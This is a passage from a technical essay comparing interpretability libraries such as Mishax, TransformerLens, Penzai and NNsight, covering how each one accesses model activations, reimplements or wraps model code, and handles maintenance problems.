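The condition uses JAX's `cond` operation because the layer number is a tracer inside a scan, so an ordinary `if` would fail. If a researcher wants activations from three layers, the carry contains three such arrays, still far fewer than 32. The greenlet loop similarly needs a JAX operation to select the right branch for each layer number.

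In preliminary benchmarks, this made compilation several times faster for "medium-sized models like Pythia 12B", an open-weight model. The compiled program ran about as efficiently as before. Kramár gives no exact times and no results for larger models, so the size of the gain for a frontier model is uncertain. Models with more blocks should generally benefit more, because only one block is compiled.

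### The release of Mishax

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind published two of these tools, the source patcher and the greenlet wrapper, as an open library called Mishax. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announcement, Mishax "enabled much of the interpretability work" behind Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open-weight Gemma 2 models.

Google DeepMind's *Mishax* is a small library, with a repository of about 73 kilobytes and only two outside dependencies, one of which is greenlet. By mid-2025, Kramár had made 15 of the repository's 19 commits. The repository includes an example that instruments the public JAX code for Gemma. In the README, Google DeepMind advises using source patching "in moderation and with care", because it breaks the usual separation between one program and another.

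As of autumn 2025, the utility had last been changed around the middle of that year, and Google DeepMind had issued no numbered releases. A tool this small may not need frequent updates, but the light maintenance suggests it is more a by-product of the team's own work than a platform for outside users.

Like Garcon's thousand lines of code, Mishax relies on much larger systems. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes storing about 20 pebibytes of activations and running shared servers to feed them to many training jobs at once. Mishax handles access to activations, which is also the main function of libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight, but it has no equivalent of that storage and training system.

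Google DeepMind may have been able to publish Mishax, while Anthropic kept Garcon private, partly because Mishax separates the patcher from the patches. The patcher is generic and contains no details of any particular model. The patches contain lines of the model's source code, but the team can keep the patches for closed models private. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, described Garcon as closely tied to Anthropic's model code.

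None of this establishes that the team uses Mishax on Gemini. The announcement mentions Mishax only in connection with Gemma Scope, and Kramár's benchmark used Pythia. The team must have some way of reading Gemini's activations, because in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the classifiers that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár worked on both projects, so some continuity between the tools is plausible, but the code for Gemini could be quite different.

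### How much JAX explains

Framework lock-in is part of the explanation. JAX is the main machine-learning library at Google DeepMind, while TransformerLens and NNsight are PyTorch libraries, so neither could run directly on the team's JAX models. The team knew about both libraries, since Kramár names them and Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, is on the team. In the same progress update, Arthur Conmy and Nanda provide TransformerLens pseudocode for an experiment on GPT-2 XL.

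To use these libraries on its JAX models, the team would have had to translate the models into PyTorch and update the translation whenever the originals changed. Moving models between frameworks is enough work for Google to automate it. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026), from several Google teams, describes a system of AI agents that converts models from TensorFlow, an older Google framework, to JAX. If such systems work well, framework lock-in will be a weaker reason to build interpretability tools in-house than it was in 2024.

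The framework seems less important given that Kramár says his solutions, apart from layer stacking, do not rely on JAX and may work equally well with PyTorch code. A PyTorch team that could not change its company's model code might want source patching for the same reason as Google DeepMind. Layer stacking is also less specific to JAX now. Kramár noted in 2024 that PyTorch had no equivalent of `scan`, but PyTorch 2.6 includes an operator of that name, as *scan.py* in Debian's copy of the source shows.

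Even if a solution works in both frameworks, JAX probably made the team's lack of control over the model code a bigger problem than it would have been in PyTorch. PyTorch users can attach a hook to any module from outside, without editing the source or asking its maintainers. Hooks cover many of the activations researchers want, so researchers would need patches mainly for values that never enter or leave a module. JAX itself has no modules to attach hooks to. Flax adds modules and a way to intercept their function calls, but the result still has to work with tracers and compilation.

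Lock-in is a poor explanation for not using an open library written in JAX. One such library, Penzai, became available in 2024, but using it would have required rebuilding each private model from Penzai's components and keeping that version current. Kramár rejected forks because they require the same kind of maintenance.

Framework lock-in also doesn't fully explain the team's work on Gemma 2. If it were the only reason for using internal tools, the team would have used an open library for Gemma 2, which has a PyTorch version, but it relied heavily on Mishax. Timing may be part of the reason, since Gemma 2 came out only about a month before Gemma Scope and much of the work probably began before the model's release. Convenience may also have mattered, as it did at Anthropic, where researchers used Garcon even for models that fit in a notebook.

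Writing an interpretability library for JAX has meanwhile become much easier. IRTK, an open JAX library inspired by TransformerLens, offers more than 170 analysis modules, and its developer describes the initial version as "vibe-coded by Opus", one of Anthropic's Claude models. The developer also warns that results may vary, so IRTK does not prove that a lab could rely on such a library. But if the lack of a JAX library were the main obstacle, a lab with Google DeepMind's resources could have written one long ago. The interpretability team would still have to connect the library to private model code and keep it connected as other teams change that code.

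## Libraries that rewrite the model: TransformerLens and Penzai

Garcon and Mishax both work with a lab's existing model code. A library can instead contain its own version of the model. Its developers rewrite the computation with an access point at every activation a researcher might want, then load the original weights into the copy. TransformerLens did this in PyTorch until version 3, and Penzai does it in JAX. This makes experiment code shorter and easier to read, but someone has to write the copy and keep it matching the original.

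### A public counterpart to Garcon

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In a note accompanying the library, he recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" when he tried to do independent research. There was good software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the core features on Garcon's interface and wanted to help people enter the field even if they "don't work at an industry org with real infrastructure".

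TransformerLens was therefore for people in a very different position from Anthropic's staff. Nanda argued that many important problems need only a small model in an online notebook, so the library didn't need a server like Garcon's. The early TransformerLens documentation emphasizes fast exploration, with as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. In 2025, supporting the maintainers' funding application on Manifund, a site for funding projects, Nanda again described open research tools as useful to "people outside big orgs". Labs that don't use TransformerLens on their largest models are passing over a tool that Nanda, its creator, did not design for them.

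### One implementation for many models

The core of the library is a class called `HookedTransformer`, a complete transformer with a hook point at every activation of interest. Its `from_pretrained` function downloads a model's weights and rearranges them to fit this one implementation. The neuron experiment looks like this:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
tokens = model.to_tokens("The bridge is in San Francisco")

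def zero_neuron(neurons, hook):
    neurons[:, :, 123] = 0
    return neurons

before = model(tokens)
after = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.4.mlp.hook_post", zero_neuron)],
)
```

The name `blocks.4.mlp.hook_post` refers to the neuron values of block 4 in every supported model. A researcher can repeat the experiment on Llama by changing only the model's name in the first line.

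To read activations, a researcher can call `model.run_with_cache(tokens)`, which returns the logits and a dictionary of the activations at every hook point. Elhage and colleagues rejected this design for Garcon because of the amount of data, but it works well on small models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. For a 1,000-token text, its attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones) take up 576 megabytes at four bytes per value. The neuron values add about 150 megabytes, and an ordinary GPU can hold both.

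Sharing one implementation makes the code harder to read, as Nanda acknowledges in TransformerLens' *Getting Started* guide. `HookedTransformer` has to cover every variation among the models it supports, so it contains separate branches for four ways of encoding a token's position and several kinds of normalisation, along with special cases for particular model families. Some designs still do not fit, so the older models T5 and BERT have their own classes.

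### Weight processing

By default, `HookedTransformer` also rewrites the weights as it loads them, to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions.

The main step concerns layer normalisation, the rescaling before each layer that the formulas in the first section left out. For a residual stream x, it computes

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / s

LayerNorm(x) = x̂ ∘ g + c

where s is the standard deviation of the numbers in x, g and c are learned vectors, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A layer then multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias B. Since multiplying entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, the two steps combine:

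(x̂ ∘ g + c)W + B = x̂(diag(g)W) + (cW + B)

TransformerLens folds LayerNorm's scale g and bias c into the linear layer that follows. It replaces the layer's weights W with W′ = diag(g)W and its bias B with B′ = cW + B, then drops g and c. The output is the same for every normalized input x because (x ⊙ g + c)W + B = xW′ + B′.

For example, the stream x = (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so x̂ = (−1, 1). Let g = (2, 3), c = (0, 1), B = 0, and let W be a single column containing 1 and 2. The original model computes (−2, 4), and multiplying by W gives −2 + 8 = 6. After folding, W′ contains 2 and 6, and B′ is 2, so the output is still −2 + 6 + 2 = 6.

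Folding makes direct contributions easier to calculate. In the original model, multiplying n₁₂₃w₁₂₃ by the unembedding leaves out the final normalisation's g. In the folded model, the unembedding already includes g, so only the centring and the division by s remain. According to the code comments in `HookedTransformer`, the unembedding directions can give misleading or incorrect results without folding.

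TransformerLens makes three other changes by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* reference:

- It centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that everything they add has a mean of zero. Each later normalisation subtracts the mean anyway.
- It centres the unembedding, which shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount. The logits change, but the probabilities do not, because adding k to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of eᶻⁱ / Σeᶻʲ by the same eᵏ.
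- It moves each attention head's value bias, a constant that the head adds to the information it carries, into the layer's output bias. A head takes a weighted average over tokens with weights that sum to 1, so the average of a constant is the constant itself.

Whether these rewrites preserve the model's output depends on its architecture. Llama uses a simpler normalisation that never subtracts the mean, so centring the writing weights would change its output. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each layer's output instead of its input, so g has no adjacent matrix to fold into. Gemma 2 limits its logits by replacing each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30). Logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, a gap of 7.8. If centring first shifted them to 10 and 0, the gap would be 9.6, so the probabilities would change.

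TransformerLens turns off the affected steps for OLMo 2 and for models with limited logits. But someone had to notice each problem and write an exception for it, and the exceptions need testing too. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows that the test run executed 66% of the file's code but neither of these exceptions.

Processed weights can also conflict with other software. Tuned Lens, a package for estimating what a model would predict at intermediate layers, applies the final normalisation itself, so its tutorial includes an instruction to switch folding off. A lab that trained linear probes on its original model would likewise have to check that they are compatible with a processed copy before using them on it.

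### How a copy drifts from the original

Jonah Larson, who took over as the main maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, describes adding new models as the biggest problem with the first two versions. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a potential bug. By version 2.0 the library supported about two dozen model families, and requests for others kept accumulating. Version 3.0 wraps Hugging Face's code instead of rewriting it. Clément Dumas makes similar criticisms of reimplementation in *nnterp* (2025), a paper about a competing library, and adds that a rewritten model cannot use optimisations made for a specific architecture.

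A copy can be mathematically identical to the original and still give slightly different results. Computers round after each operation, and half-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. Folding changes which numbers the computer multiplies and rounds, so it introduces discrepancies that stay small in most models.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to small differences. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model uses, and their outputs may be quite different. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on software for training language models, gives a simple example in which one program selects experts 2 and 7 for a token and another selects experts 2 and 8.

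TransformerLens's developers tested this on Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in half precision. TransformerLens's *Special Cases* page reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logit error. That is small compared with the 0.6 by which neuron 123 changed a logit in the earlier example, and an error of that size in one logit changes a probability by at most about 0.05 percentage points. But the page doesn't report the largest errors, and a token that goes to the wrong expert could have a much larger error than average. The developers recommend skipping weight processing or using higher precision.

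Larger discrepancies occur in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine generates text and separate training software reruns the same weights on it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes how the two can use different experts for the same input, which makes their outputs differ more. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this in a 24-layer model that uses four experts per layer. The two programs used the same experts in every layer for only 8.0% of tokens, and on average their experts differed in 3.69 layers. The standard deviation of the logit differences was 0.240 for tokens where the experts matched in every layer and 0.457 where they differed in at least seven.

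These figures come from two programs built for speed, so a careful reimplementation would probably do better, but they still show a problem for interpretability. If a researcher sets a neuron in expert 7 to zero but the copy has sent the token to expert 8, the intervention has no direct effect on that token, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron is unimportant.

Developers can make the programs use the same experts. In Miles, the inference engine can record its selections for the training software to reuse. For a 1,000-token text and the 24-layer model above, the record would take up about 0.4 megabytes. An interpretability library could also reuse such a record, but developers would first have to instrument the original model's code to get it, which reimplementation was supposed to avoid.

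Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, usually produce a single number and have no unembedding. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying them, does not build on TransformerLens because TransformerLens's main analysis functions assume an unembedding over a vocabulary. A frontier lab studying its own reward models would have the same problem, even if the rest of the architecture were ordinary.

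### Penzai: the model as data

Penzai also contains its own transformer, but with quite a different design. A Penzai model is a JAX pytree, a nested structure of Python objects and arrays that JAX can traverse. The structure matches the forward pass step by step. If a feed-forward layer multiplies by a matrix, applies a function and multiplies by another matrix, the model contains three objects in that order. A researcher changes what the model does by editing this structure.

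Most of the structure consists of combinators, layers that only connect other layers. `Sequential` runs its parts one after another, and `BranchAndMultiplyTogether` runs several in parallel and multiplies the results. `Attention` passes values between its parts but has no parameters itself. Different models use different arrangements of these pieces, so Penzai does not need the conditional branches that make `HookedTransformer` hard to read, and a loaded Llama model contains only Llama's steps.

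Array dimensions have names such as `seq` for the token's position and `neurons` for the feed-forward layer. This removes a common source of mistakes, because nobody has to remember that neurons are in the third dimension. In Penzai, the neuron experiment could be:

```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class ZeroNeuron(pz.nn.Layer):
    def __call__(self, neurons, **side_inputs):
        return neurons.at[{"neurons": 123}].set(0)

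edited = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(transformer.model_parts.TransformerFeedForward)
    .pick_nth_selected(4)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.BranchAndMultiplyTogether)
    .insert_after(ZeroNeuron())
)
before = model(tokens)
after = edited(tokens)
```

The selector `pz.select` finds the point in block 4's feed-forward layer just after the layer computes its neuron values. It inserts a new layer there and returns an edited copy of the model. The original doesn't change, and the two share the same weights in memory, so a researcher can run either one without attaching or removing hooks.

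Saving an activation takes more care because of JAX's leaked tracers. Penzai stores the activation in a `StateVariable` inside the model. Before JAX transforms the function, Penzai finds these variables in the tree and turns them into ordinary inputs and outputs. The function then returns the activation, as it does with Harvest, and the researcher doesn't have to pass it along by hand.

### Replacing a layer with a linear approximation

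Direct editing is most useful for changes that hooks express badly. A hook receives a value and returns a value. To replace a whole layer f with a linear approximation, the software has to run f at one input, calculate its derivative there and apply the approximation at another input:

f(b) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(b − a)

Penzai can wrap the existing layer in a combinator called `LinearizeAndAdjust`, which does this with JAX's built-in differentiation. A PyTorch user could write something similar, but would have to replace the module as well as attach a hook.

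Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial notebook, shows why a researcher might want this. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The tutorial gives Gemma a sequence of 20 digits twice in a row, and the model predicts most digits correctly the second time. Disabling four heads, one in block 20 and three in block 21, removes this ability, and re-enabling any one of them brings it back.

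The tutorial then separates the routes by which these heads affect the answer. It adds an array dimension called `worlds`, so that one forward pass runs six versions of the model in parallel. In the first, the four heads are off. Each of the others restores one more route:

| Route restored | Change in the correct digit's logit, relative to the average digit |
|---|---|
| Straight from the heads to the output | +1.5 |
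| Through the information that later attention heads carry | +1.1 |
| Through the choice of which tokens later heads attend to | −0.9 |
| Through the linear approximation of feed-forward layers | +3.7 |
| Through the rest of the feed-forward layers' response | −1.7 |

The feed-forward layers mostly amplify the copied digit, and their non-linear part then reduces the effect. A researcher who only switched the heads on and off would see the total change of 3.7 but not these opposing effects. The numbers come from one demonstration on one digit sequence, and the tutorial presents the work as exploratory.

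Penzai's companion, Treescope, displays models and arrays as interactive diagrams in a notebook. It became a separate package in July 2024 and also works with PyTorch models and other JAX libraries. A lab could use Treescope without rewriting anything, as Johnson intended.

### Penzai's criticisms of TransformerLens

Johnson criticises TransformerLens for making users manage the global state of hooks and for not supporting efficient text generation or computation on several devices. The criticism of hooks still partly holds. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the run, but a researcher can also attach hooks that stay on the model and accidentally affect later experiments. Penzai avoids this by editing a copy of the model.

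The criticism of TransformerLens's text generation is too strong, at least for the documented version. By default, `HookedTransformer` stores the attention layers' intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it does not recompute them for each new one. But it lacks the many other optimisations of an inference engine, and it supports quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) only for 4-bit Llama models.

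Johnson was closer to the truth about support for multiple devices. `HookedTransformer` can place different blocks on different GPUs, but TransformerLens' *Releases* page still called this feature "experimental" in version 2.14, and it doesn't split a single layer across chips. The new loading method in version 3.0 launched without this option, so for users of that method the criticism was more accurate in April 2026 than when Johnson made it. Penzai gets its multi-device support from JAX.

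### Penzai's status

Penzai is a permissively licensed open-source library that is easy to mistake for Google DeepMind's internal interpretability system. Johnson is the sole author of the 2024 workshop paper on Penzai and thanks a colleague in it for supporting the open-source release. The paper demonstrates Penzai on Gemma 7B, and neither the paper nor the main documentation mentions running it on Gemini.

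Penzai's development has also slowed. Its *Releases* page lists frequent updates in the summer of 2024, including one that added Gemma 2 that August. No later release added a model family. Version 0.2.5, from April 2025, only fixed a broken test and was still the newest version on PyPI in late November 2026. Google DeepMind could have a private version with more features, but there is no public sign of one.

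The release notes also record a typical reimplementation error. Llama and Mistral encode a token's position by rotating certain vectors, and a setting called the wavelength controls how quickly the rotation changes with position. Penzai began supporting these models in June 2024 but didn't convert the wavelength correctly until December. A model with the wrong wavelength can load and run normally while computing incorrect attention patterns. The version that fixed this also added a check for possible incompatibilities in every changed setting of a Hugging Face model.

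### What rewriting would require of a lab

A lab could use either library without publishing its architecture. `HookedTransformer` accepts a custom configuration, and Penzai's components can be combined into new models. The lab would write any missing parts privately and load its own weights. For a small research model with a standard design, this might take little more than renaming and reshaping the weights, so a proprietary architecture is a weak reason to avoid TransformerLens on such models.

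Supporting an unusual architecture takes more work, but money is hardly the obstacle for a frontier lab. TransformerLens's maintainers asked for $13,000 to fund two people for two months while they replaced its central design. AI has also made this work cheaper. MaxText, Google's open JAX code for training language models, now includes instructions that help an AI agent add a new model. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft support for new architectures in TransformerLens.

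Keeping the copy correct is harder. A rewrite needs the same kind of upkeep as the forks that Kramár rejected, except that engineers have to translate each change into the rewritten model, while they can often merge changes into a fork automatically. They would also have to reproduce the sharding and fast low-level code that let the original run at full size, although JAX makes the sharding easier.

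Unlike outside developers, a lab can run the original model and the copy on the same inputs and compare their outputs whenever the code changes. When MaxText's developers added one recent model, they wrote a mapping for its weights and tests that compared results on TPUs using the real weights. Such tests would catch an error like Penzai's wrong wavelength if the test texts were long enough. For mixture-of-experts models, the lab would also have to decide how much disagreement to accept, since an exact match would be unrealistic if its own training and inference software choose different experts.

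The main benefit of rewriting models is that they all end up with the same names and functions, but a lab can get this with less work. Anthropic's engineers could put consistently named probe points into their own model code, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team could add names by source patching. Outside researchers cannot get Meta, Google and Mistral to agree on names, so a shared reimplementation made sense for them.

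## Libraries that wrap existing model code: NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens 3.0

A wrapping library runs the original model code and adds access points around it. NNsight has worked this way from the start, and TransformerLens switched to this approach in April 2026. These libraries are the best test of whether labs build internal tools because their architectures are proprietary.

### Experiments as graphs

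In the version of NNsight current in late November 2026, the neuron experiment on Llama looks like this:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):
    before = model.output.logits.save()

with model.trace(text):
    model.model.layers[4].mlp.down_proj.input[:, :, 123] = 0
    after = model.output.logits.save()
```

The module names come from Hugging Face's Llama code. NNsight gives each module an `.input` and an `.output`, which a researcher can read or assign to inside the `with` block. NNsight discards these values when the block ends, except those marked with `.save()`.

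The developers call the `with` block a tracing context. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, NNsight intercepted each operation inside the block and recorded it in a graph instead of running it immediately. When the block ended, NNsight merged that graph with the model's own computation and ran the two together.

The formal version has two kinds of node. A model's computation graph consists of values V and operations A, where the operations are PyTorch modules. An edit is a small graph of its own, with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

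- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value from the model into the edit.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry a value from the edit back into the model.

The neuron experiment needs one of each:

neuron values → set number 123 to zero → edited values → `down_proj`

The first arrow is the getter and the last is the setter. All the edits in an experiment together make up the intervention graph.

To keep the merged graph free of cycles, a getter from v to a′ and a setter from v′ to a are allowed only if there is no path from a to v or from v′ to a′. For example, a researcher can't copy block 10's output into block 4 during a single forward pass, because block 10's output depends on block 4 and each value would have to exist before the other. That copy needs two passes, one to save the value and one to insert it. Copying from block 4 to block 10 works in one pass.

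Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate NNsight's interface by setting three neurons in block 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code with NNsight and six with ordinary PyTorch hooks.

The saving in lines is small, and the graph mainly helps by separating the experiment from the machine that runs it. NNsight could store a graph as a JSON file, check the shapes of its arrays without running the model, and send it to NDIF, the NNsight team's shared remote service. The team considered an interface like Penzai's but found `with` blocks easier to use and read, as it explains in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post to PyTorch's developers.

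### From graphs to threads

Recording a graph has the same drawback as JAX's tracers: an ordinary Python condition cannot test a value inside the block. From version 0.5, NNsight works differently, as NNsight's guide for AI coding agents explains:

1. NNsight takes the source code of the `with` block and compiles it into a function.
2. It starts that function in a separate thread.
3. When the function asks for a module's input or output, the thread waits.
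4. The forward pass reaches the module, and a PyTorch hook hands over the real tensor.
5. The forward pass waits while the researcher's code runs, and continues when that code asks for another value or finishes.

This is close to Google DeepMind's greenlet loop, but it uses a thread, which JAX isn't designed for. Because the tensors are real, researchers can now print a value or use it in an `if` statement.

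The rule against cycles has become a requirement that code request activations in the order the model computes them. Each thread follows the forward pass once, so requesting block 5's output before block 2's causes an error or leaves the thread waiting forever. Using real tensors also introduces a new source of mistakes. If a researcher saves an activation and then zeroes it in place, the saved value becomes zero too, because both names refer to the same memory. Copying the activation before changing it prevents this.

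Hooks on modules still miss anything that never enters or leaves a module. In GPT-2, for example, the attention calculation happens partway through the attention module's `forward` method. NNsight's `.source` feature reaches such steps by rewriting the method while the program runs, so that every function call inside it becomes an access point:

```python
attn = model.transformer.h[4].attn
result = attn.source.attention_interface_0.output.save()
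```

Printing `attn.source` lists the method's code with the name of each available step beside its line.

Google DeepMind's source patches solve the same problem, but researchers write each patch by hand and can insert any code. NNsight instruments the whole method automatically, and researchers have to use the names it generates from the code. Both depend on details of the model's code that its maintainers may change. If a maintainer renames the function behind `attention_interface_0`, the old name stops working. The number at the end of the name appears to count repeated calls to the same function. If so, adding a call to that function earlier in the method could make an old name refer to a different step without raising an error.

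### What a wrapper inherits

Wrapping the original model code removes the differences between a copy and the original, including differences in how they route tokens to experts. This holds only for the program the lab wraps, so a separate inference engine may still route tokens to different experts.

The wrapper also keeps the original code's inconsistent names. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* lists three names for the final normalisation alone: `model.norm`, `transformer.ln_f` and `model.final_layernorm`.

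Changes by the original code's maintainers cause worse problems. Up to version 4.53 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, each Llama or Qwen block returned a tuple whose first item was the residual stream, so experiments used `output[0]` to get it. Since version 4.54, released on 25 July 2025, these blocks have returned the stream directly. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

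The reason is that `[0]` is valid in both cases but means different things. On a tuple it selects the stream for the whole batch. On an array it selects the first text. Consider a batch of 32 texts and this line:

```python
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

Before the change, it zeroed the whole vector at the last token of every text. Now it zeroes only the last number in the vector, at every token of the first text, and leaves the other 31 texts untouched. Python raises no error for this, but it does for `[:, -1, :]`, which means the same thing in the old version, because the selected array now has only two dimensions. A researcher who left out the final colon could therefore miss the problem.

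The change came in a release meant to make the library faster and less bloated. According to overctrl's *release notes* (2025), Hugging Face's developers had cut the code files for the standard Llama models to 500 lines. This was a sensible improvement for most users, since few of them index into a block's output. GPT-2 has since changed too. In an earlier PyPI description of NNsight, GPT-2's layers return tuples, but in the description for NNsight 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026, a block's output is a plain tensor. Hugging Face is still releasing new versions quickly, and its library had reached version 5.22 by late October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

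A wrapper can also read only what the original code computes as a separate value. Fast attention programs such as Flash Attention never store the full table of attention probabilities, so a researcher who needs it has to switch to a slower implementation. A library with its own copy of the model can compute the table every time, but this makes the library slower for everyone.

At a lab, the people who maintain the model code are the interpretability team's colleagues, and the lab can test its experiments against each change before merging it. But as with Kramár's patches, the interpretability team still has to notice when a change alters what an access point means.

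### Standard names and tests in nnterp

Dumas wrote nnterp to fix the naming problem without going back to reimplementing models. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the main modules of more than 50 models to a common scheme. For example, GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, and the original names still work. It also provides accessors such as `model.layers_output[5]`, which return the residual stream whether the block returns a tuple or an array.

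Each time a researcher loads a model, nnterp runs four kinds of test:

- The outputs of modules have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities, if the researcher has enabled them, sum to 1.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers has effects only where it should.

Dumas reports that these tests caught the Transformers 4.54 change on the first day. He describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler errors. They would probably miss a rescaling change that can break a source patch without raising an error, because the shapes would stay the same and interventions would still have an effect.

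The common scheme is also fairly coarse. It covers blocks, attention layers and feed-forward layers. Dumas leaves the values inside a feed-forward layer to future work, so a researcher running the neuron experiment still has to know that Llama's second matrix is called `down_proj` and reach it through NNsight's own interface.

### Why TransformerLens stopped rewriting models

TransformerLens used uniform names down to individual neurons, but the shared implementation behind them, which Larson calls "a beautiful design in theory", made new architectures slow to add. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, uses a class called `TransformerBridge` to put the old interface on top of Hugging Face's code.

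The connection between the two is an adapter, a short description of where one architecture keeps its standard parts. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* includes full examples for Llama and GPT-2, from which these entries come:

| Part | Name in TransformerLens | Llama's code | GPT-2's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
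| Stack of blocks | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| First feed-forward matrix | `mlp.in` | `up_proj` | `c_fc` |
| Second feed-forward matrix | `mlp.out` | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| Final normalisation | `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |

Besides this mapping, an adapter contains settings, such as the type of normalisation, and rules for rearranging weights. For example, Llama stores the query weights of all its attention heads in a single matrix. In a model with 32 heads and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a rule splits this 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into 32 matrices of 4,096 by 128, one per head, so a researcher can study the weights of a single head.

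TransformerLens places a `hook_in` and a `hook_out` on every mapped part. The neuron values are the input to the second matrix, so the hook function from the previous section now attaches like this:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
after = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.4.mlp.out.hook_in", zero_neuron)],
)
```

Old hook names still work as aliases. The bridge loads the original weights without folding or centring them, so researchers who need the processed weights have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Anyone who moves an old analysis of direct contributions to the new class without making that call may get different numbers.

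TransformerLens 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. The two counts use different units, and most of the 9,000 must be sizes or fine-tuned versions of the same designs, but coverage has clearly grown. The maintainers have a tool that runs the original model beside the wrapped one and compares their activations. A model can be listed as supported without having been tested, and a public table shows which models have passed.

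TransformerLens 3.0 still reimplements some model code. For GPT-2, the bridge itself computes attention patterns from the scores so that researchers can change them. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* warns that the order of operations and the rounding precision are easy to get wrong wherever an adapter reimplements a calculation. The same errors affected the old version, which reimplemented more code.

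TransformerLens 3.0 launched without several `HookedTransformer` features. It could not split a model across GPUs, and researchers could no longer change the context length or load only the first few layers. The maintainers had not yet worked out how to load quantized models under the new design, and support for Mamba, a family of models without attention, was a rough proof of concept.

Later releases have filled some of these gaps. The current TransformerLens reference for the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge` module lists options for spreading a model over a chosen number of GPUs, limiting the memory used on each, and changing the context length. It also explains how to pass in a quantized model that is already loaded. Hugging Face's loading code handles most of this.

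`HookedTransformer` could start a forward pass at a later block, using a saved activation as input. This is useful for trying many edits near the end of a model. In a 32-block model, an edit to block 28 (counting from zero) affects only the last four blocks, so rerunning those alone would take about an eighth of the computation. The bridge cannot do this because it wraps Hugging Face's code, which contains the loop over blocks. The maintainers considered replacing that code at run time but rejected the idea as too fragile. NNsight's `skip` function replaces one module's computation with a supplied value, which should give much the same result.

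The TransformerLens maintainers plan to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version. nnterp and TransformerLens 3.0 have therefore independently arrived at the same design, which keeps the original model code and adds a thin layer of standard names.

### Putting a private model behind a wrapper

If an unusual, secret design were what kept labs from using open libraries, wrapping should have largely solved the problem. With NNsight, a lab with a PyTorch model needs no adapter. In this example, the lab's engineers have called their stack of blocks `stack` and the second feed-forward matrix `contract`:

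```python
model = NNsight(private_model)

with model.trace(tokens):
    model.stack[4].ff.contract.input[:, :, 123] = 0
    after = model.output.save()
```

The lab would need to write a little more code to pass in text instead of tokens, or to combine several experiments in one batch. NNsight is one of several libraries that accept any PyTorch model. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares seven interpretability libraries, five of which do. TransformerLens, which had not yet released version 3.0, was one of the two that did not.

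Using TransformerLens now takes an adapter. For the feed-forward layer of the same invented model, the entry would be:

```python
"mlp": MLPBridge(name="ff", submodules={
    "in": LinearBridge(name="expand"),
    "out": LinearBridge(name="contract"),
}),
```

The complete mapping for a Llama-style model is about 35 lines long, and TransformerLens's documentation calls the work "mostly bookkeeping". The lab does not have to maintain a fork, because it can keep the adapter in a private package that the library finds automatically, as TransformerLens's *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains.

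This route assumes some of Hugging Face's conventions. The standard loading function chooses an adapter by reading the architecture's name from a configuration file in Hugging Face's format, which a lab may not use. The lab could write such a file or build the bridge directly from a model it has already loaded. It would also have to write a new component for any layer that works unlike the existing components. Even so, judging by the size of the existing adapters, someone who knows the model could do this work in days or weeks.

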